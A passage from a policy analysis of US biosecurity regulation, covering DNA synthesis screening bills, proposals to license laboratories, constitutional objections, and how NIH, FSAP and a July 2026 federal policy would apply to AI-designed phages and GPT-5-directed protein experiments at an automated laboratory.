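Suppliers have commercial reasons to want such a law. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it can undercut one that doesn't. Gammack argues for national rules partly because California is considering its own bill, AB 1864, and differing state rules would be difficult to administer. The suppliers' interest does not make their argument wrong, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator.

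In June 2026 the leaders of several AI companies joined the campaign by signing an open letter to Congress. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist David Baker, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They wrote that AI could erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands, and asked Congress to require suppliers to screen orders and keep records that investigators could use to trace a weapon.

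Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* names two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, as the letter's organisers, and two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, among its signatories. The support is broad, but the AI companies were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, which is easier than inviting new limits on their own products.

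The White House has since used funding conditions to impose part of this system. On 5 November 2026 it issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life sciences money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Machines that print DNA in the laboratory may run only jobs authorised by an approved screening system, apart from limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers with only private customers can ignore it, though a supplier that sells to universities may decide to screen all its customers.

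| Measure | Who must comply | What it controls | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky Research Review Act | Federal agencies and applicants for life sciences funding | Federal money for high-risk research | Exclusion from funding |
| S. 3741 | Suppliers of synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines to U.S. customers | Orders and customers | Court orders and damages |
| H.R. 3029 | Nobody, because its standards are voluntary | Methods of screening | None |
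| November 2026 White House policy | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Where they buy DNA, RNA and synthesis machines | Loss of funding for up to five years |

The House Science Committee says on its *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* page that the bill would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Common standards would help suppliers that already want to screen, but other suppliers could still refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine S. 3741 with another House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. As of April 2026, AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* page listed no action on S. 3741 after its introduction.

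### Licensing laboratories and experiments

A national biosafety agency could review private experiments directly, which neither the funding board nor a DNA supplier would do. The failed bills of 1977 had the same aim, and FSAP already provides a working model for listed pathogens.

John Steinbruner and three colleagues at the University of Maryland set out one of the most detailed schemes in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007). They proposed that governments license laboratories and scientists who do certain high-risk research, and require independent review of each project before it begins. Local committees would review the least dangerous projects, a national authority would handle more dangerous work, and an international body would decide on the few experiments that could threaten the whole world. The rules would cover universities, companies and government laboratories.

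Richard Ebright, a chemical biologist at Rutgers University, made a simpler proposal to a Senate subcommittee in August 2022. He wanted a single federal agency that neither performs nor funds research to oversee the most dangerous pathogen experiments. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an example, since it licenses civilian nuclear reactors but does not build or promote them.

Separating the regulator from research would address GAO's complaint that the agencies behind FSAP run their own laboratories. The nuclear comparison is less helpful for enforcement, because a reactor is large and hard to hide, while many biological experiments need only ordinary equipment and a small sample of a microbe can be grown into a large one. An agency would still depend on scientists to apply for permission, on colleagues to report violations, and probably on controls over materials such as synthetic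 DNA.

It would also have to decide what to license. Requiring a licence for every microbiology laboratory would be simple to understand but would cover thousands of low-risk ones. Licensing individual experiments could be much narrower, but every scientist would have to work out whether a project needed a licence. Steinbruner's scheme combines the two by licensing people and places in advance and reserving individual decisions for the more hazardous work.

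Congress is not close to creating such an agency. S. 3741 would give the White House science office 90 days to examine existing biosafety powers and draw up a plan to improve them. A report to Congress would follow on whether the government needs "a new government entity". Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) write in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* that the bill drew in part on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's call for reform of biosafety and biosecurity oversight. A study could settle which agency should do what, but the government would need further legislation to stop private experiments.

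### Scientific freedom and the First Amendment

Opponents of a general licensing statute can argue that it would restrict free speech. They can start from the accepted principle that the First Amendment protects the publication of scientific results. Since scientists cannot publish findings they were never allowed to make, opponents can conclude that banning an experiment in effect bans the resulting speech.

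The argument's second step is the most open to attack, because a government may regulate physically risky conduct even if this makes some speech impossible. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card as a protest. It held that a law may limit expression in this way if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts speech no more than necessary. Preventing an epidemic would easily count as an important interest.

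An agency's refusal to license an experiment would be harder to defend if the agency refused because the results would be dangerous for people to know. Because that reason concerns the content of the knowledge, a court might demand a much stronger justification. The Risky Research Review Act requires its board to consider information risks, but it mostly avoids this problem because it applies to federal funding, and the government has wide freedom to choose what research it pays for. If Congress put the same requirement in a licensing law for private laboratories, scientists would have a much stronger case against it.

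Another argument for scientific freedom is practical rather than constitutional. The American Conservative's *Rand Paul* quotes Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, warning the Senate in 2024 that if the rules make pathogen research too hard, "we will be less prepared for the next emerging biological threat". Supporters of a statute reply that a board can weigh the benefits of such research case by case. That works only if the board decides quickly and includes people who understand the research's purpose.

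### Vague definitions and the courts

A statute with penalties has to be clear about what it prohibits. The Risky Research Review Act requires applicants to state, under penalty of perjury, whether an experiment "may" make a pathogen more dangerous. Because biology is unpredictable, almost any change to a virus might do so, and a cautious scientist could feel obliged to answer yes for a very large range of experiments.

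The list of named pathogens makes research easier to classify, and an honest mistake would not be perjury, because perjury requires a deliberate falsehood. Ebright said that the 2024 version's definitions would cover less than 0.1% of biomedical research. He supports the bill, and Biosafety Now's account does not include a calculation, so the figure is best treated as an estimate of what the sponsors intended. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by letting scientists request a binding ruling before they sign. The bill gives the board the final decision on disputed classifications but does not create a procedure for advance rulings.

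Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended this practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. A future biosafety agency could therefore classify a new technique as gain-of-function research and lose in court because a judge read the statute's definition differently.

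But under the ruling, Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, within limits that courts enforce. The bill seems to do this by giving the board "final and ultimate authority" over its definitions in disputes with agencies and applicants. Judges might still conclude that the phrase settles arguments inside the government without binding the courts. Clearer wording would help, as would giving the board explicit power to add types of research by regulation.

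The courts' closer reading of statutes is a bigger obstacle for a president who tries to regulate private laboratories without a new law. The federal committee of 1977 considered using the government's power over communicable diseases for this purpose. In 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let the CDC use that power to halt evictions during the pandemic, partly because Congress had not clearly authorised such a broad measure. Regulating laboratories is much closer to disease control than regulating landlords is, but a court would probably still want clearer authorisation from Congress before allowing a national licensing system.

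### Slow amendment and cost

A detailed statutory list of forbidden experiments could be obsolete before anyone is prosecuted under it, because biology changes faster than Congress passes laws. Mistakes in a statute can also last for years. In 2018, for example, a judge dismissed a ricin charge because of outdated cross-references in the law.

Congress can avoid much of this by putting the lasting principles in the statute and leaving the lists to an agency, as it did for FSAP. S. 3741 would have Commerce review its rules at least every two years and let it quickly add worrying sequences on a provisional basis. The Risky Research Review Act would let its board add pathogens and types of research by majority vote, but the act fixes the select agent list as of the day of enactment and provides only for additions. If FSAP later removed a microbe, as it did with three species of *Brucella*, scientists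 might still have to treat it as a select agent under the act.

The bill authorises $30 million a year for the board for ten years, less than 0.1% of NIH's annual budget. Universities and agencies would bear other costs, because every life sciences applicant would have to make the declaration and agencies would have to check it. A laboratory could also lose staff or a season's samples during the 120-day review. A licensing agency with inspectors for private laboratories would need far more money, and Congress has little basis in the published proposals for estimating how much.

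### Research moving abroad

Opponents also fear that strict rules would send research to countries with weaker ones, leaving the world no safer and the United States with fewer scientists. That would happen only if researchers could find money and suitable laboratories abroad, and if the host country did not adopt similar rules.

A refusal by the proposed funding board would not bind a scientist who moved abroad, but the scientist could not take the federal grant along. The board would also review federal funding for projects in foreign countries, so a university could not avoid review by passing a grant to a foreign partner. A licensing law for private companies would give them a stronger incentive to move, since they could take their own money with them. Biotechnology companies' decision to stay in Cambridge is only partly reassuring, because they expected to get their permits.

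The size of the American market may give foreign DNA suppliers a reason to follow U.S. rules. S. 3741 would cover anyone who sells to customers in the United States, wherever the seller makes the DNA. Hopkins argues that such requirements could lead foreign companies to adopt screening without a treaty, and notes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. A foreign supplier with no American customers would not have that reason, and American courts would have little power over a foreign supplier that secretly broke the rules.

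## AI-proposed experiments under each set of rules

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in Palo Alto, California, reported that AI models had written complete virus genomes, some of which produced working viruses. Five months later, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that a model had chosen tens of thousands of protein-making experiments for a robotic laboratory. Both projects count as AI-proposed experiments here, although people set the goals and did much of the work. Neither project involved a dangerous microbe, so they needed few permissions. Which ones they needed depended on the biology involved, where the work was done and who funded it.

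### Bacteriophages designed by AI

The viruses from Stanford and Arc are bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and not people. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two models that learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot's model does in text. They chose a well-studied phage with only 11 genes as a template and a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* as the target. The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team screened them by computer, built nearly 300 and found that 16 produced working phages. A mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that resisted the template phage, which a comparable mixture of natural phages could not do.

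Public accounts describe the project's precautions in more detail than its approvals. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the team took more care than scientists usually do with phages and offered its procedures as a possible biosafety framework. Neither Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* nor CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* names a committee that approved the work.

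The NIH Guidelines cover genetic engineering at Stanford because the university takes NIH money for it, and they would cover Arc if it did too. But a phage that infects only a harmless laboratory bacterium probably belongs in one of their lowest categories, so either the work was exempt or the PI had to notify the IBC by the time it started. FSAP does not list the phage. The first virus genomes written by AI may therefore have needed no advance permission, which is reasonable for such a low hazard.

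As a precaution, the models' developers also left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi out of the training data. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised this in a commentary that *Science* published alongside the paper. But they warned that further training could partly undo it, as Scientific American reports, and said nobody yet knows how easy that would be or how much it would achieve. They said AI can now compose viral genomes but "the governance to safely steer it does not" exist, according to CIDRAP, and they wanted new policies from NIH and international bodies.

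### Protein experiments chosen by GPT-5

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes OpenAI and Ginkgo's work on cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists make a protein without living cells by mixing DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria. OpenAI's GPT-5 model chose the recipes, robots at Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston mixed the ingredients and measured the protein, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of a standard fluorescent protein from $698 to $422 a gram, about 40%.

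People still played a large part in this "autonomous" laboratory. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions that the robots followed, prepared the materials and loaded the machines. GPT-5 suggested new ingredients, but people decided which to buy. In the first three rounds, a second language model acted as a "principal investigator" (PI) and criticised the designs, and its scores helped determine which ones the robots ran. The researchers could not establish that the scores identified better designs, and later rounds did not use them. The second model had no legal standing as a PI, because a model cannot take on a PI's duties.

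OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes software that checked, before each experiment, whether the robots could physically carry out the design. For biosecurity, the company refers to its Preparedness Framework, a policy it wrote for handling dangerous AI capabilities. The announcement does not mention approval by a biosafety committee or a government agency.

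The recipes that GPT-5 chose probably needed no such approval. Under the Guidelines, research begins when someone puts engineered molecules into an organism, cell or virus, and these mixtures contained no organisms, cells or viruses. Staff did grow engineered bacteria to supply the cell contents. They also put the DNA they had built into bacteria, and an outside company then produced it in bulk. But such laboratory strains normally need only biosafety level 1, and Boston requires a permit for recombinant work only at level 2 or above. Whether the Guidelines applied to Ginkgo's bacteria would depend on its NIH support at the time.

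NIH's August 2026 draft policy could change the rules for growing the bacteria, which would probably need prior approval if Ginkgo received any NIH money. A single IBC member could give that approval. The AI system's choices were about the mixtures, the part of the project with the fewest rules, and these would apparently stay outside the policy because they are not modified cells, viruses or organisms.

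### Computational design under the July 2026 policy

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 distinguishes designing a biological agent from making one. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent and the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF research, the policy applies even if the plans came from a computer model.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of foreign concerns. A federally funded group in the United States could therefore design a dangerous virus on a computer without breaking the ban. The group would face the ban, or review by the ITPRB, once it sought federal money to make the virus.

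The group would still have some duties at the design stage. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a PI who applies for a federal grant for computational biology must assess the project and confirm the result in writing. The assessment must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks, which are broadly the dangers of what people might learn. An agency could decline to fund a design project it found alarming, but the policy would not require it to.

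There are good reasons to leave computational work unregulated. A file cannot infect anyone, scientists use the same methods to design vaccines, and a ban on dangerous designs would require officials to judge software with many possible uses. But a file can be copied and sent to a laboratory that no federal review body oversees, and refusing to fund the construction of a virus does not stop others from building it if the design is already public.

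The strength of each side's case depends on how much work remains between a design and a working virus. In the phage project, only about one in twenty of the genomes the team built produced a working phage, even with a simple template that biologists had studied for decades, so laboratory testing was clearly essential. But 300 attempts is not many for a well-equipped laboratory, which makes this evidence only modestly reassuring about future designs.

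Under the White House policy on high-risk life sciences, the White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no power to stop a project. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding biological research that uses AI. It also reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could help malicious people make harmful pathogens.

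Under the policy's definitions, a microbe is a biological agent if it can harm any "living organism", including bacteria. A phage that infects new strains of bacteria could therefore meet one of the seven outcomes, a change in host range. Ordinary phage research still falls outside the ban because of the second requirement, that the work could seriously harm society. A PI who applied for federal money to repeat the phage project would have to decide that it could not cause such harm and sign a statement saying so.

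### Novel agents in the NIH draft

NIH's August 2026 draft mentions AI once, in its definition of a "novel agent or organism". The draft defines this as something that was deliberately designed and does not exist in nature, and one example is "organisms generated by synthetic biology in conjunction with artificial intelligence". A virus that a person designed without AI would also meet this definition. The draft does not specifically require the PI to tell the IBC that an AI system was involved.

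NIH would have to act only on novel agents that have no risk group or recommended containment level in the federal biosafety manual, although the definition alone could include almost any engineered microbe. The bacterium in the opening example has a well-known parent, so an experiment that changes one of its genes would not normally go to NIH, even if an AI system proposed it. An experiment involving a virus with no recognisable parent probably would go to NIH.

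An IBC that received a proposal for such a virus would have to ask NIH to set the minimum containment, and it "may not approve such research until authorized by NIH". The same sentence also requires authorisation from any other federal, state or local body with authority over the research. If Boston's health commission refused permission for the virus, a Boston university's IBC would breach NIH's terms by approving it.

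#### Veto or containment decision

Until NIH answers, it has a veto as defined here. The experiment may not start, neither the PI nor the university can override NIH, and the university could lose its funding if the work goes ahead anyway. The draft sets no deadline for NIH to decide on a novel agent, so the wait could be long.

NIH's eventual answer looks more like a decision about containment. The draft's list of NIH's duties includes "determining the appropriate containment level" for novel agents. The list expressly lets NIH disapprove an institution's biosafety assurance, but it contains no similar power to disapprove an experiment. If NIH required level 4 containment, most universities would have to give up the project or find a partner, because few have a level 4 laboratory. A university that had one could go ahead with its IBC's approval.

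If NIH's reviewers thought that nobody should make the virus, they could argue that no containment level is appropriate, but the draft does not clearly allow that conclusion. If the PI wanted federal money, the agency could refuse it under the July policy. If the university was paying, NIH would have to stretch its power over containment, or delay its answer and hope that the PI dropped the project. NIH could resolve this by stating in the final text whether it may refuse authorisation altogether.

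#### Agents with no parent

The draft is also unclear about whether harmless novel agents such as the phages need NIH's decision. One passage requires that decision for novel "biological agents", a term the draft limits to microbes that cause human disease, so a phage would not need it. Another passage refers only to novel "agents". Under that wording a phage might need NIH's decision, unless the IBC concluded that the phage posed no potential risk to human health and so fell outside the policy.

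For synthetic organisms, the draft requires PIs and IBCs to consider where each genetic sequence came from, what it does and whether the sequences might be more dangerous together. They must look at the highest risk group among the sources and start by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host.

This method suits a virus assembled from known pieces, but an AI-generated sequence may have no original host. When King and colleagues first tested their models, parts of the generated sequences matched nothing in a large database of known DNA. An IBC reviewing such a sequence would have to rely more on predictions of the sequence's function, which might also come from software. The committee could also require higher containment until laboratory tests reduced the uncertainty, and the draft supports such caution for unfamiliar combinations.

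### Four proposals compared

The table applies the federal rules to four hypothetical proposals from an AI system. The university has NIH support for recombinant research. The new virus is not on any list, and experts think it might seriously harm people but cannot be sure. No city or state rule applies.

| Proposal | NIH rules | FSAP | July 2026 policy | Must the laboratory wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
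| Routine gene change in the opening example's bacterium, at the university | IBC approval | Not covered | University checks the project, which should not need the ITPRB | Yes, for the IBC |
| New AI-designed virus, at the university | IBC approval, after NIH sets the containment if no existing category fits | Not covered, unless it counts as a form of a listed agent | Federal money: ban, or ITPRB review and an agency decision. Private money: checks and an annual report | Yes, for the IBC and possibly NIH |
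| The same virus, at a company with no federal money | Voluntary | Not covered, with the same exception | Voluntary | No |
| Restricted experiment with a select agent, at either | University: IBC approval if the work involves genetic engineering, and sometimes NIH's too. Company: voluntary | Registration and approval of the specific experiment | University: as for the new virus, if the work meets either definition. Company: voluntary | Yes, for FSAP at both |

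For the routine gene change, an AI system's involvement adds no step to the IBC's usual review.

The rules for the university and the company differ most for the new virus. The company could start making it at once, while the university would have to wait for its IBC before changing even one gene in the bacterium, although the virus might be much more dangerous. This gap existed before anyone used AI to design a genome. AI could make it more important if it lets firms with few specialist staff attempt designs that once needed an experienced research group. Neither of the two documented projects tested this, because experts ran both.

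FSAP might cover the virus in either place if it was close enough to a listed one. Its rules include genetically modified forms of listed agents, but because the list names specific microbes, it is unclear whether the rules cover a virus that is related to one of them but clearly distinct. A company in doubt could ask FSAP. If FSAP thought the virus should be listed, the health department could add it by regulation, but the department would first have to know that the virus existed or that someone planned to make it.

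Both laboratories need FSAP's permission for the restricted experiment, even though the company has no federal funding. Making a pathogen resistant to treatment is one of the July policy's seven outcomes, so a funding agency might have to refuse the university money for an experiment that FSAP had approved. The U.S. Government policy does not change the select agent regulations, so FSAP's permission would remain valid and the university could look for private money.

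NIH's draft also leaves unclear whether FSAP's approval would replace that of the university's IBC, though NIH more likely expects both. The draft requires IBC approval for work with the most dangerous pathogens and with select agent toxins. But it lets research that another federal agency regulates "proceed under the oversight of the other federal agency" once it has the necessary approvals, which a PI could read to mean that FSAP's approval is enough.

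### What AI authorship changes

The July policy defines a PI as the "senior or key person" who seeks or receives federal research money. Its definition of key personnel covers "individuals" who contribute substantively to a project's scientific development or execution. GPT-5 contributed substantively to the Ginkgo experiments, but a model is not an individual in the ordinary legal sense, so a person has to sign the forms and take responsibility for the work. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court similarly held that an AI system cannot be an inventor because the patent statute requires an individual.

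A PI with a federal grant must tell the agency if the project's aims or key personnel change. Replacing one senior scientist with another would count, but replacing an AI model with a more capable one would not, unless the aims changed too. The main source of a project's ideas could therefore change without anyone having to tell the agency.

A PI may also find it harder to sign for an AI system's ideas than for a colleague's. GPT-5 explained its analysis and next hypotheses in laboratory notebook entries that its supervisors could read, but the phage models produced DNA sequences without explanations. Either way, the PI must decide whether the experiment could have a dangerous outcome, and a model's written explanation may not fully reflect how it arrived at the design. A PI who knowingly gave a false answer would not be excused because a model suggested the experiment, but one who could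 not foresee what an unfamiliar sequence would do might make an honest mistake.

#### Rules that depend on intention

Some rules depend on what a person meant to do. The restricted-experiment rule on drug resistance, for example, covers deliberately giving a listed agent a resistance trait or selecting for one. If a scientist sets a goal and lets an AI system choose the steps, and one step produces a resistant strain the scientist did not want, the scientist could argue that nobody acted deliberately. FSAP could reply that the laboratory deliberately ran the step, and that people remain responsible for procedures they hand over to software. No court appears to have decided how "deliberately" applies in such a case.

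The July policy largely avoids this problem. A substantial risk of a listed outcome is enough to bring a project under the ban, even if nobody intended that outcome. This wording is easier to apply to AI-directed experiments than a test of intention, but it also makes an honest PI more likely to discover unexpectedly that a project is banned.

#### Proposing an experiment and running it

None of these rules requires a review body's approval before an AI system suggests an experiment. Neither recommending a hazardous experiment to a user nor reading the recommendation triggers IBC review or FSAP registration. The duties begin when someone applies for funding, acquires a controlled material or prepares to start the work. Criminal law could apply earlier if someone was trying to develop a biological weapon, but a scientist with a peaceful purpose would not normally commit that offence.

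The model's developer is therefore outside the review system unless it also runs, sponsors or takes federal money for the research. OpenAI staff helped design the Ginkgo study and are among its authors. If the work had been federally funded, some of them might have counted as key personnel. A company that only sold access to a general-purpose model would have a much weaker connection to the experiment.

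NIH's draft policy would cover research "conducted at or sponsored by" a funded institution, so a university could not avoid review by paying an outside robotic laboratory to run experiments designed by an AI system. The draft also requires an assurance from the institution that conducts covered research, so the outside laboratory might need its own arrangement with NIH before it could accept the job. If an AI company hired a robotic laboratory and neither received NIH money, neither would have to follow the policy.

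Under FSAP, everyone with access to a select agent needs individual approval after an FBI check, and access includes using or manipulating the agent. An engineer at an outside AI company who could direct the robots remotely might therefore need approval. The check identifies people whom the law bars from access, so the FBI cannot run it on a model. FSAP would have to address the model's role through the laboratory's security and biosafety plans.

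### Repeated experiments and amendments

An IBC approves research as described to it, and an FSAP registration covers specified agents, activities, people and places. If an AI system revises its experiments after every result, the work can go beyond what was approved or registered without anyone deciding to start a new project. The laboratory may then need an amendment, depending on what has changed.

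Under the present Guidelines, a PI must get approval before modifying research that required IBC approval. The draft's more precise test would require the IBC or its delegate to approve any change with "potential impact on the original biosafety assessment" before the work went ahead, and would let a single member approve a minor change. FSAP requires an amendment before any change to what the registration specifies. The table applies the draft's test and FSAP's rules to changes that a repeated experiment might involve.

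| Change between rounds | New IBC approval under the draft? | FSAP amendment or approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Different amounts of harmless ingredients | Usually not | Usually not, if the registered work covers it |
| A different microbe, or a new gene that could alter the risk | Yes | Yes, if the registration does not already cover the agent or activity |
| A move to another laboratory room | Yes, if it could affect containment | Yes, unless the room is already registered for that work |
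| A new person handling the microbe | Only if it affects the safety assessment, for example through training | Yes, and the person needs approved access |
| A new AI model, or internet access for the existing one | Only if it could affect the safety assessment | Only if it changes registered work, security arrangements or who has access |
| A step that is a restricted experiment | Yes, if the original approval did not cover it | Yes, specific approval of the experiment |

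The Ginkgo project went through several of these changes. After the third round, its staff changed the DNA that carried the protein's gene, improved the preparation of the cell contents, and gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and data analysis software. Performance jumped in the next round, but so much had changed that nobody can say how much the new tools contributed. A biosafety committee would recognise the new DNA as a possible reason for an amendment. The new tools changed what the model could propose but did not by themselves alter any biological material, so a PI might reasonably conclude that the draft did not require a report.

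That conclusion would be sound for protein mixtures, since almost any recipe is harmless, but less so if the system could choose genes or microbes. An IBC could then specify the system's permitted choices in its approval, so that expanding those choices would count as a change to the approved work. The draft allows this because it lets a committee attach conditions, but an IBC would need a member or adviser who understood the software.

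Reviewing every round separately would defeat the purpose of automation. The last three rounds at Ginkgo tested about 15,000 mixtures in two months, which is less than the ITPRB's 90-day target for a single review. A committee that met once a month could not consider each batch before the robots were due to run it.

A review body could instead approve a range of experiments in advance. The PI would specify the microbes, the types of genetic change, the largest quantities and the containment, and the AI system could choose freely within those limits. Smith and colleagues set similar limits for technical reasons, confining GPT-5 to designs within a "predefined operational envelope" that included the available ingredients and the permitted volumes. Human scientists work this way too, since a PI can run many tests under one IBC approval or one FSAP work objective.

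A broad approved range can also include experiments the reviewers never imagined, as seems to have happened when Boston approved the disputed Omicron work. An AI system that searches thousands of options may reach the edges of that range much sooner than a person would. Reviewers could set narrower limits for experiments with living pathogens and require a person to check in after a fixed number of rounds or an unexpected result.

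The July policy already requires something like the second of these. PIs must assess their federally funded work continuously. If a project begins to meet the definition of potential DGOF research, they should halt it, prepare a risk-benefit analysis with the local review entity, and tell the agency. A PI who reads an automated laboratory's results once a week could miss the point when the work should have stopped.

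### Whether the laboratory waits

A review body's legal power to refuse an experiment is useful only if the laboratory waits for its decision. In a conventional laboratory, the scientist who must wait would usually do or supervise the work. In an automated laboratory, the software may have the next experiment ready within minutes of the last result, and the robots will run it unless someone has set them to wait.

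The Ginkgo project shows that software can block unsuitable designs. GPT-5 generated twice as many designs as the researchers needed for each round because some failed the automatic checks. A laboratory could add biosafety rules to such checks so that the software rejects any design with a microbe or type of change that the IBC has not approved. The laboratory could also require the biosafety officer to release each batch in person.

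However, automatic checks miss some errors. Two of the 480 plates of experiments from the six main rounds had fundamental flaws that the researchers discovered only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed a fixed ingredient volume to make room for more of the others, and the mixtures exceeded the size limit. The researchers then added a check to prevent a repeat. In the other, a unit conversion error left every mixture with only two ingredients, and no protein formed.

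A failure rate below 1% is very good for an exploratory project, and both errors were harmless. But if the size limit had been a condition of an IBC's approval, the laboratory would have breached it before anyone noticed. Under the NIH draft, the university would then have had to report the violation to NIH, and the IBC would have reviewed the experiment only after it had been run.

Neither the July policy nor the NIH draft specifically requires a laboratory to install software that blocks its robots from running unapproved experiments. Both make the PI responsible for keeping covered work within the rules, though NIH or another agency could require technical controls as a condition of an award. A private company outside the rules could install the same controls, but its managers would decide what the software blocked and when to switch it off.
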